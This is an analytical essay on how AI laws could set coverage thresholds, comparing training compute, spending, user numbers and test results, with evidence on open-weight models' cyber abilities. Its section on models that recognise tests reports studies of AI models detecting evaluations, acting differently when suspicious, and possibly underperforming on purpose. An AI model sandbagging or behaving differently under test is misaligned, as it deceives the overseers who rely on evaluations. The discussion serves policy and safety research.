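| 14 months | 1.8 times | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |

The central estimate is close to the threefold fall, but it predates the models that matter here. The index scores above allow a rough check on more recent years. The updated R1 used about a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scored 16 points higher, some 26 months later. Matching GPT-4 in May 2025 therefore took at most a fifth of the compute it had taken in March 2023, so the compute needed fell by a factor of at least 2.1 a year. The true rate must have been higher, perhaps much higher, because R1 did far more than match GPT-4. Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 don't give a reliable yearly rate, because comparing an inefficient model with a later, efficient one makes progress look faster than it is.

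If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, a model trained with about 10^25 operations at the end of 2026 would be as capable as one trained with 10^26 at the time of the veto. To keep covering the same capability, the state would have to lower its threshold by the same factor every year, and the law would reach smaller and smaller developers. If the state left the threshold unchanged, the law would still cover the biggest new models, but more and more models below the threshold would have abilities that once seemed alarming enough to justify regulation.

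Distillation, the mechanism Ashwinee Panda suggested, makes a small model's count of training operations even less informative, because the small model benefits from the large model's training but its count excludes those operations.

### Cybersecurity

Hacking requires no laboratory, so if small general models are going to be dangerous, the danger should show up early in cybersecurity. Most of the good tests compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. The two groups are defined by access, not size, but open-weight models were a fair stand-in for models below the threshold of 10^26 operations, at least until early 2026. The leading open-weight models from May 2025 to January 2026 that have an Epoch AI estimate took between 4 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly 17 to 25 times less than the threshold.

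*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers two Chinese models from 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, then stalled. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

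AISI concluded that the open models were four to seven months behind the closed ones, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to use. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with a closed model.

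The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result, rating GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. In its full assessment, CAISI added that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August. It uses the same base model, and its developers say that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws, on its own. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced five months before their article, as the first model able to build sophisticated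 exploits. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying a free rival as dangerous, but an outside test supports their finding. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

None of these tests came with a figure for GLM-5.3's training compute. Epoch AI puts GLM-4.7, which Z.ai released in December 2025, at 4.4 × 10^24 operations. Z.ai would have had to increase its training compute more than twentyfold in eight months to pass the 10^26 threshold, which is possible but seems unlikely. If GLM-5.3 is below the threshold, it is the best single piece of evidence for Newsom's forecast about smaller models. It doesn't support his forecast about specialized models, because it is a general model that happens to be good at these tasks.

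Antares, a family of tiny open-weight models that look for flaws in code, is the closest case of a model that is both small and specialized. *Cisco's tiny open-weight AI hunts bugs, beating Gemini* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their maker, the network company Cisco, claims they outperform Google's Gemini and systems in the class of OpenAI's GPT. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it covers finding flaws but not exploiting them. An attacker needs to do both, and defenders want to find flaws too. Even so, it shows how a narrow model could beat much larger ones at a task with obvious potential for misuse.

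Results on other tests are harder to interpret. On BB Arena, a benchmark of 100 simulated web vulnerabilities, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 in November 2026. The leader, Claude Opus 5, solved 22, a difference too small to be meaningful. "Flash" usually denotes a smaller, faster model, although the benchmark's site does not give sizes. DeepSeek's model also beat Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved 12. Larger models did not always do better, but small models often did poorly. Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of small models, solved none. The site's publisher sells security training data, so it has something to gain from a benchmark that most models fail.

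### How far smaller models lag

The evidence against Newsom's critique is that smaller models have mostly lagged behind larger ones. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores on the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index and warn that some rest on only a few tests.

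| Model | Access | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | closed | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | open | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | closed | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | closed | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | closed | 171 |

The lag of six to seven months is measured up to October, but GLM-5.3 was released about four to five months after the closed models on either side of it, which fits AISI's range. It was still 11 points behind the leaders and did not quite match Mythos Preview, despite Anthropic's comparison.

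The lag in general ability is shorter, averaging four months since January 2026 by Epoch AI's measure. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and cyber tasks. The trial with novices is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from tasks that a model can complete on a screen.

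The leading models sometimes pull further ahead of the rest. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability when it appeared. AISI has tracked cyber abilities since 2023, and the most capable model in its tests has always been a closed one. It is harder to establish whether that model was also the largest, because companies rarely publish training compute.

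Comparing different versions of the same model shows the effect of size more clearly. OpenAI sells its models in full, "mini" and "nano" versions, and Epoch AI also has scores for their general ability.

| Version | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 150.0 | 156.1 |
| Mini | 145.6 | 148.7 |
| Nano | 141.0 | 146.2 |

In each generation, the larger version scores higher. But within seven months, the new mini version had come close to the old full version, and the new nano version had slightly outscored the old mini. The margins of error are several points wide, so the exact order is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* supports this pattern with a broader estimate from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less. Models that small are almost certainly trained with far fewer than 10^26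 operations.

Whether this evidence vindicates Newsom depends on which comparison he was making. If he meant that small models would become as dangerous as contemporary large models, the test results count against him, at least for general models. If he meant that they would reach the level of danger that SB 1047 was written to address, he was probably right about cybersecurity, and it took less than two years. That level of danger matters even if larger models are more capable, because an attack that could do $500 million of damage is just as harmful either way.

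The delay still has value. AISI treats it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before everyone has similar tools. A law that covers only the largest models could also use this delay, because it would require tests of a dangerous ability in the models where it is likely to appear first. But four to seven months gives a company little time to repair its software and is much too short for a legislature to pass a new law.

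Newsom also suggested that smaller models might be *more* dangerous than large ones. Outside narrow specialties, there is little to support this on ability alone, but differences in access could still make it true. A developer can monitor a closed model, ban users who abuse it and withdraw it if necessary. The developer can do none of this once people have downloaded an open-weight model, and AISI notes that users can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A weaker model that anyone can run in private may well lead to more harm than a stronger one under supervision. That danger comes from how the developer released the model, and a large open-weight model would pose the same problem.

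## How the expert report compared possible triggers

A model's danger depends on what it can do, what its makers built it for and who can get access to it. Training compute measures none of these directly, so the Working Group that Li, Cuéllar and Chayes led after the veto had to consider what else a law could measure. In a short chapter of the group's June 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues offer a way to choose what to measure, but they don't recommend a particular number. The report takes no position on any bill.

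### Four families of threshold

The experts define a threshold as a rule that compares a measured quantity with a set value, so that anyone above the value faces more scrutiny. American law has many thresholds. To spare small businesses paperwork, the federal Fair Labor Standards Act exempts those with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from some record-keeping. The Federal Reserve gives extra attention to banks with $250 billion or more in assets, because their failure would do the most damage.

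Risk rises gradually, but any threshold imposes duties at a single point, so a developer just above 10^26 operations has duties that a nearly identical one just below it does not. Lawmakers also tend to pick quantities that are easy to measure, even when the risk that worries them is not. Bommasani and colleagues accept both defects as part of using thresholds. They sort the possible triggers into four types and compare each with an existing law.

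| Family | Example for AI | Comparison from other law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | Employers with at most 10 workers are partly exempt from keeping logs of work injuries |
| Cost-level | Compute-related cost of developing a model | Under the Clean Air Act, a plant needs a permit if it emits, or could emit, 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year (250 tons in some industries) |
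| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead in any accessible part |
| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act puts heavier duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

Two of the comparisons make the AI triggers look better than they are. A lead test measures the poison itself, and any competent laboratory will get about the same reading, whereas an AI test score is only a sign of an ability, which is only one part of what a possible harm would require. The pollution rule is also based on something close to the harm, while compute is an input, so a permit rule based on how much fuel a plant burns would be a closer match. The pollution comparison does work well for timing. The Clean Air Act covers plants that *could*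 emit too much, which lets regulators act before a plant opens, and a developer can similarly estimate its compute before training starts.

### Matching the threshold to the aim

The experts' default rule is to choose the threshold that fits the policy's purpose. If legislators want to shield startups, they should exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. If they want to discourage misuse of a dangerous ability, they should sort models by their results on tests of that ability. If they are worried about disruption from very wide adoption, they should look at how many people use a model and for what.

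Under this rule, one threshold can't serve both the purpose of SB 1047 and the concerns in Newsom's veto message. The bill addressed mass casualties and attacks on infrastructure, which call for tests of dangerous abilities. Newsom's complaint about critical decisions and sensitive data calls for a measure of impact. Bommasani and colleagues note that impact depends on the type of use as well as its amount, and give hiring, housing and criminal justice as examples.

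Three imaginary developers show how much the choice of trigger matters. A laboratory with 30 employees and little revenue has used 10^24 operations to train a genome model with a dangerous ability. A supermarket chain with 200,000 employees has trained a small model to forecast sales. An AI company with 1,500 employees and $2 billion in revenue runs a popular chatbot that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and could help someone break into a power company's network. Suppose legislators want to cover the laboratory and the AI company but not the supermarket chain.

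| Trigger | Laboratory | Supermarket | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 employees | missed | wrongly covered | missed |
| More than $500 million in revenue | missed | wrongly covered | covered |
| More than 10^26 operations | missed | left alone | covered |
| Dangerous ability found in tests | covered | left alone | covered |
| More than 10 million users | missed | left alone | covered |

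Only the test results sort all three correctly, and only if a good test for genome models exists and somebody runs it.

### Three practical tests

Bommasani and colleagues therefore add practical considerations to the default rule. One is determination time, the point at which anyone can first know the quantity. Developers who know early that a law will cover them have longer to prepare, and some duties make no sense if developers find out late. The experts give the example of a rule on handling training data, which a developer can't follow if it learns only after release that the rule applies. A test-based trigger would have caused the same problem in SB 1047, which required protection against theft before training began.

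Measurability covers how hard a quantity is to measure and whether people agree on the method. The experts warn that without agreement, a law may stall while people argue over the details. External verifiability is whether anyone other than the developer can check the result. The experts cite an earlier New York AI law under which companies decided for themselves whether it applied to them, and noncompliance was widespread.

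The experts did not apply every test to every quantity. In the table below, the entries marked "inferred" are not theirs.

| Quantity | Determination time | Measurability | External verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Before training (inferred) | Easy, except for contractors and affiliates (inferred) | Good, from payroll and tax records (inferred) |
| Revenue | End of each accounting year (inferred) | Good, under standard accounting rules (inferred) | Good, from audited accounts or tax filings (inferred) |
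| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Fairly authoritative methods, but complex for newer practices such as distillation | Possible for those who run or monitor the computing facilities |
| Evaluation results | After development | Unsettled, with no agreement on which tests to trust | Possible, if outsiders can repeat the tests |
| User numbers | After release | Developers may not know, especially for open models | Weak without monitoring of the market (inferred) |

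A threshold based on headcount does well on every practical test but indicates almost nothing about danger, so the practical tests alone are not enough to choose a threshold. The types of threshold best suited to preventing misuse tend to do worst on these tests.

The entry on measuring compute is a little generous, because what to include in the count is still unsettled, even though the arithmetic is not in dispute. One of the experts' two sources for "fairly authoritative" methods, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), argues that some earlier recommendations would let developers game the count, for example by leaving out work on versions of a model that they later discarded.

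In comments the Working Group received in April 2025, Arnold and Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI proposed four more tests (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025). They suggested asking how closely a quantity tracks the risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly companies can tell whether they qualify, and how well it holds up over time. The final list still had three tests. Leaving out risk tracking and changes over time matters little, because the default rule covers the first and the experts discuss the second separately. Leaving out evasion is more serious, because a company can replace employees with contractors and a developer can arrange for a model to do badly on a test. Arnold and Bernardo rate compute as hard to evade because a developer that wants the ability usually has to use the compute, though they concede that distillation is a significant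 obstacle.

### Company size and company spending

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the first family, generic developer-level thresholds, is "generally undesirable". They give DeepSeek as an example of a small company with a hugely influential model, and point out that even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by headcount. A threshold based on size would also cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. The laboratory and supermarket columns above show these two errors.

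Three weeks later, the Carnegie Endowment published *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, in which Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law should cover the large companies at the frontier of AI instead of particular models or uses. They thank Carnegie's president, Cuéllar, who had co-led the Working Group, for his comments. Their sample trigger is spending more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planning to spend that much in the current one. Only spending on broadly capable models counts, so the supermarket would not be covered however large it grew.

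Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that many dangers don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm from a careless company and use it to build its own powerful model. An employee might sabotage the systems that check for dangerous behavior. A company might run dozens of small models together, each below any compute threshold, and get something as capable as a large one. They compare AI companies with banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's own procedures fail. Drugs, by contrast, make sense to regulate one at a time, because what the maker does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make it more dangerous.

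A company-based law also does not need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. If each new model requires a safety report, someone must decide which of these changes create a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report at regular intervals on any major new abilities found in any of their models, and report major decisions in between. This seems a real advantage, although it concerns what a law requires more than whom it covers. They acknowledge that a law could get much of the benefit by using a model-based trigger, such as having trained one model with 10^26 operations, and then applying duties to the whole company, which they call a sensible intermediate step. SB 53, signed less than three months later, combined a compute threshold with a revenue tier.

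Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger does fairly well on the three practical tests. A company knows its budget before it trains a model, and auditors can check its accounts. The trigger is weakest on measurability, because a company like Google would have to separate research on broadly capable models from its other machine learning work. A company might also split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and that a sham would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier.

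The larger problem is that a $1 billion spending threshold would miss developers it should cover. At $3 per chip-hour, DeepSeek-V3's final training run would have cost about $8 million. DeepSeek could have spent a hundred times as much on other research and still stayed under the threshold. The threshold would also miss the genome laboratory, and Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave narrow systems aside. They write that company-based regulation may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer. They worry that strict limits on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty, and prefer heavy investment in making infrastructure harder to attack.

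The Working Group's objection therefore holds against headcount and total revenue, but only half of it applies to spending on AI. A spending threshold would exclude supermarkets but could still miss a developer like DeepSeek. The experts warned only against "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the industry, which leaves room for a threshold based on AI spending. According to Lawfare, the executive branch was considering a similar idea in 2026, a self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Its founders would still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

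### User numbers

Bommasani and colleagues call both evaluation results and downstream impact "promising" for policy on safety and corporate governance, but the two serve different purposes. Downstream impact, measured by user numbers, fits harms that grow with use, such as those from a biased hiring model that thousands of employers rely on. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators can consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

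For weapons and cyberattacks, user numbers are nearly useless as a trigger. One user can be enough to cause harm, and a model known to only a few hundred biologists may pose a greater risk than a popular chatbot. The count also comes too late for a developer that has published a model's parameters, because it can't take them back once the number of users passes a limit. The developer may not even know the number, since one download can serve one person or a whole company. The experts acknowledge this gap in the data and suggest monitoring the market by other means. With better data, user numbers would be a good trigger for the law on deployment that Newsom seemed to want, but not for a successor to SB 1047.

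### Test results as a legal trigger

Evaluation results fit the aim of preventing misuse much better, but according to Bommasani and colleagues, it is hard to know which evaluations to trust. They hoped for guidance from the US and British governments' testing institutes, and thought that companies' own safety frameworks, checked by outside auditors, might lead to agreement. Some commenters on their draft were less hopeful about auditors, who had no settled standards and often could not get access to the models. In a summary for clients on its blog, Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington left out the favorable verdict on evaluations and mentioned only developer-level thresholds and compute.

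Setting a pass mark is harder than it sounds. Suppose a law covers any model that solves at least 20 of 100 hacking tasks. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each task, its score has a standard error of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. Its score would usually fall somewhere between 12 and 28, and whether the law applied would be roughly a coin toss. Narrowing that range to between 18 and 22 would take 1,600 tasks. Compute estimates are uncertain too, but models differ in compute by factors of ten or a hundred, so, as Arnold and Bernardo note, most developers can easily tell which side of the line they are on.

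A score also depends on the tester's effort. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, do better on many tasks when they have longer to work on them. A law would have to specify how much time, which tools and how many attempts the model gets, and these rules would need updating as practices changed. Even a precise score may predict little about how much a model helps people in practice. In Hong and colleagues' trial with novices, help from leading chatbots did not clearly improve participants' performance in the laboratory.

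Then there is the effect on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if dangerous abilities bring a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for them. Let V be what the company gains from knowing about such abilities, t the cost of testing, p the chance that the tests find one, and D the cost of the duties that follow. Without the law, it would test whenever V was greater than t. With the law, it tests voluntarily only if

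V > t + pD

If the tests cost $1 million and have a 30 percent chance of finding something that triggers $20 million in duties, the knowledge has to be worth $7 million to the company to justify testing. Without the duties, it would only have to be worth $1 million. The state could order companies to test, but it would then need another trigger to decide which ones. This disincentive to test seems to be the strongest objection to relying on evaluations alone, and better tests would not remove it. A government that ran the tests itself could avoid the problem if it had access to every relevant model.

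### The federal experiment

The federal government has since tried something close to this. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, set up classified tests of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities. The order has the director of the National Security Agency determine which models are "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, 2026). The deadline for defining that term was 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On 3 August the White House said it had finalized a voluntary testing framework, but it disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covered as an unanswered question.

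The one real advantage of secrecy is that a developer can't train a model to do badly on tests the developer has never seen. But secrecy also hides the government's criteria from developers and the public. The Working Group did not anticipate this problem in its test of external verifiability, which reflected a concern that developers would hide their figures from the government. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned clients that they would have limited ability to challenge a designation based on a classified record.

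Participation is officially voluntary, and Just Security stressed that the order created no mandatory licensing, but the stakes may still be high. By late June, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears. A developer facing such a decision would want to see the evidence for it.

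The Working Group had looked for guidance to a civilian institute that the government has since renamed twice. By November 2026 the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The institute's British counterpart still publishes detailed tests, such as those of GLM-5.2. A California law that depended on published American results would have lost its source of information within about a year of taking effect, through no decision by the state.

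In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado urges Congress to have the institute develop and regularly update a definition of frontier models based on dangerous abilities. This is the right goal under the rule that a definition should match the policy's aim, but reaching it would require a stable, open institute.

### Models that recognize tests

A model may respond differently if it detects that it is being tested, so even a well-run public test may not show how the model behaves in ordinary use. Lead limits for toys don't have this problem, because a toy contains the same amount of lead inside a laboratory as outside it.

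Models are getting better at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. It asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about every transcript, such as whether it seemed to come from a benchmark, and averaged the answers into a score, so a transcript with four out of five answers for "evaluation" scored 0.8.

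They then calculated how often a randomly chosen evaluation would score higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three closed families. OpenAI's scores, for example, rose from 0.78 to 0.83 over three releases. Open models have the problem too, since *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found evaluation awareness across a set of 37.

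These figures are probably close to an upper limit on how often models notice tests unprompted, since the researchers asked them outright. They also don't show that a model acts on what it notices. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, has mixed evidence on that question. Among dangerous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible, the reasoning contained hints that the model suspected a test in 19 percent of single-exchange cases and 6 percent of cases where the model controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the cases with such hints. When it seemed suspicious, it acted unsafely 24 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent otherwise.

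If a model with those rates suspects a test in a share *s* of cases, the test will report an unsafe rate of

0.24*s* + 0.39(1 − *s*)

With suspicion in half the cases, the result is 31.5 percent. The test would then understate the danger by about a fifth, which would matter for a model near a legal threshold but not for one far above it. But suspicion may not be the cause, because the most blatantly dangerous tasks may both look like tests and be the easiest to refuse. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one case, a model reasoned that refusal might be the expected response, then carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

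A trigger based on abilities would fail if a model deliberately did badly on a hacking test to appear harmless. Earlier research has shown that models can underperform on purpose. Evidence that they can tell when doing so would benefit them makes this more worrying, but it doesn't show that released models hide dangerous skills from their testers. For now, noisy scores and the incentive not to test are probably bigger obstacles to a legal trigger based on abilities.

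### Tests as a second stage

Many of these problems are smaller if a test does not have to decide coverage alone. Arnold and Bernardo recommended using compute as a first filter and tests of ability as a complement. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues similarly that any trigger in the federal framework, even a classified test of abilities, should serve only as a screen. Regulators would also consider how widely people use a model, how its developer released it and what incidents follow.

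The EU's AI Act has a version of this in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but, as Maldonado explains, the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. SB 1047's first version had a similar exemption, called a "positive safety determination". Such exemptions reverse the incentive that troubled Ball and Ramakrishnan, because they give developers a reason to test their models. Somebody independent has to check the tests, however, since a developer also benefits from careless testing that finds fewer abilities.

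An exit can release harmless models that the first stage caught, but adding dangerous models that the first stage missed requires a separate mechanism. Under the EU's act, a panel of scientists can alert the regulator to a model that may pose a systemic risk, even if it meets none of the numerical criteria. This could cover a model like DeepSeek's R1, but probably not the genome laboratory, because the EU's rule applies only to general-purpose models.

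## The report's verdict on training compute

The Working Group neither endorsed nor ruled out training compute, by far the most common trigger in existing AI law. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that thresholds based on cost, including compute, "should not be used alone". They think compute, if lawmakers use it at all, may work best as an "initial filter", an easy way to find developers who may deserve closer scrutiny. They add that compute may still be the most attractive cost measure, because money spent and data set size are hard to compare between developers.

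Lawmakers could follow this advice in ways that have opposite effects. A law that required both high compute and high revenue would cover fewer developers than a compute threshold alone, while one that required either high compute or a dangerous test result would cover more. The state could also use compute as a filter to choose which models to examine, then use the results to decide what their developers must do. Only the "either/or" version would reach the small models that worried Newsom. The experts lean towards the filter, though they also point to the EU's AI Act, whose scientific panel can flag models below the threshold.

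### The case for compute

The Working Group credits compute with three strengths: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before training, and companies that run or monitor computing facilities may be able to check it. These match the report's three practical tests, and none concerns danger. The group's source, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), also argues that compute is hard to evade and tracks both cost and risk. Heim and Koessler call the link with risk the most important feature and perhaps the most controversial. The Working Group left that link off its list, so its case for compute rests mostly on convenience.

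Lennart Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study by Erben and colleagues, which is more guarded about that convenience. It finds no standard method of measurement that works across different designs and ways of training. Erben and colleagues would have developers report two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters, and take the geometric mean. If the hardware gave 1.3 × 10^26 operations and the parameters gave 0.8 × 10^26, the result would be

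√(1.3 × 0.8) × 10^26 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26

and the model would just cross a threshold of 10^26.

They think a developer typically knows only a few weeks before the main training run that a model will exceed a threshold. That is enough time to tighten security against theft, but a regulator could learn little about the risks of a model that does not exist yet.

Outside checks on training compute work best when a developer rents its chips. The cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model's design. A developer with its own data center, like xAI in Memphis, has no cloud company to confirm its figures. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This might expose a developer that understated its total, but it would also flag one that had found better methods. They doubt that comprehensive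 checks are feasible without new legal powers or international agreements.

### Different kinds of data and the biological threshold

The experts' first objection is that models for different kinds of data, or modalities, use very different amounts of compute. An amount that is ordinary for a chatbot may be enormous for a protein model. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, adds that models for writing code tend to need less compute than other language models, while multilingual models tend to need more because the languages have to share the same parameters. A single threshold could therefore burden developers for supporting more languages, even though this has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

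One answer was the separate threshold of 10^23 operations in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later rescinded. It applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Many university laboratories could afford to exceed it, because 10^23 operations cost about $200,000 at the chip prices used earlier. The order required developers to report to the federal government their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters and what they found in adversarial tests. A laboratory could meet those duties more easily than the yearly outside audits in SB 1047.

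Hooker thought the threshold for biological models might be too low. The protein model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it by a factor of six, and models near or above it did not seem decidedly riskier than earlier ones. She also pointed out that if "primarily" means more than half, a developer could avoid this threshold by adding enough ordinary text to bring the biological share of the training data below 50 percent. Adding slightly more text than genome data to Evo 2's training would double its compute to about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, still far below the general threshold. The extra training would cost about $5 million. Hardly anyone would pay that to avoid a report to the government, but heavier duties would make doing so more tempting.

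Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold for biological models made sense. Such a threshold depends on a reliable relationship between compute and ability, which researchers had established much less firmly for biology than for language. For narrow tools, such as those that predict a protein's structure, data quality matters much more. These tools also need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers. Heim and Koessler saw a better case for applying one to large models trained on sequences, such as ESM3, though the evidence there was thin too.

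The biological threshold therefore seems to be a defensible way to find models worth testing but a weak measure of which ones are dangerous. It at least shows that lawmakers can adapt a size test to one specialized field without lowering the threshold for all models.

### Better methods and a moving frontier

Bommasani and colleagues also warn that compute thresholds may need very frequent updates, because developers keep getting the same performance from less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this trend the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. Heim and Koessler don't regard it as evasion, because the methods improve for everyone.

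Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, rather than repeatedly lowering it, because the lower number covered too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of tracking a fixed level of ability. If that is the aim, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow.

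One of their suggestions is to set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, that would have been 5 × 10^25 operations in the summer of 2025. This threshold would have covered GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, which roughly matched Grok 4 half a year later. Hooker instead proposes setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but the law would cover the same share of models every year, however many were dangerous.

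*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) raises a deeper doubt about following the frontier. In its mathematical model, each increase in scale brings a smaller improvement, so the advantage of very large models over cheap ones shrinks. If this is right, a law that covers only the largest models will eventually single out a few that hardly differ from hundreds of others. The lead had not disappeared by late 2026, at least in cybersecurity, where the best closed models still scored well above GLM-5.3, but a lead of several months is a small one for a law to depend on.

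### What happens after training

The experts' third objection is that training compute has limited power to predict risk because it doesn't reflect how developers distribute models or how people use them. The count is the same whether a developer keeps a model on its own servers or lets anyone download it, and whether the model has ten users or ten million. Hooker points out that two models can have equal counts even if only one has had safety training.

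Heim and Koessler describe the link between compute and risk as a chain. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, the error correlates with its abilities, and its abilities correlate with risk. Each link is imperfect, and the imperfections compound. Suppose each correlation is 0.8, which is strong, and the errors at each step are independent. The correlation between compute and risk is then

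0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Squaring this gives about a quarter, the share of the variation in risk that compute would account for. The 0.8 is invented, but the calculation shows how compute can predict performance well and danger badly.

Developers are also using more of their compute for inference, which means running a finished model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that inference already used about four times as much compute as training. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best one, but this doesn't add to its training compute.

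Repeated attempts are particularly useful in hacking, because the attacker can usually tell when one has worked. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

DeepSeek V4-Pro allows about 70 attempts for the price of one with a closed model. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of success, 70 attempts would give a 76 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail the same way every time. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) similarly expects gains from extra inference to level off, and doubts that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times as much inference. He still thinks the shift toward inference threatens to break the whole approach of regulating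 by training compute.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 with heavy use of inference. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations and then improved could match an unimproved one trained with 10^26.

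But developers improve their large models in the same ways. Arnold and Bernardo told the Working Group that for any fixed amount of inference, the model with more training compute still tends to do better. This reply is strong if the law is meant to find the leading models, but weak if it is meant to find every model that can do a particular kind of damage.

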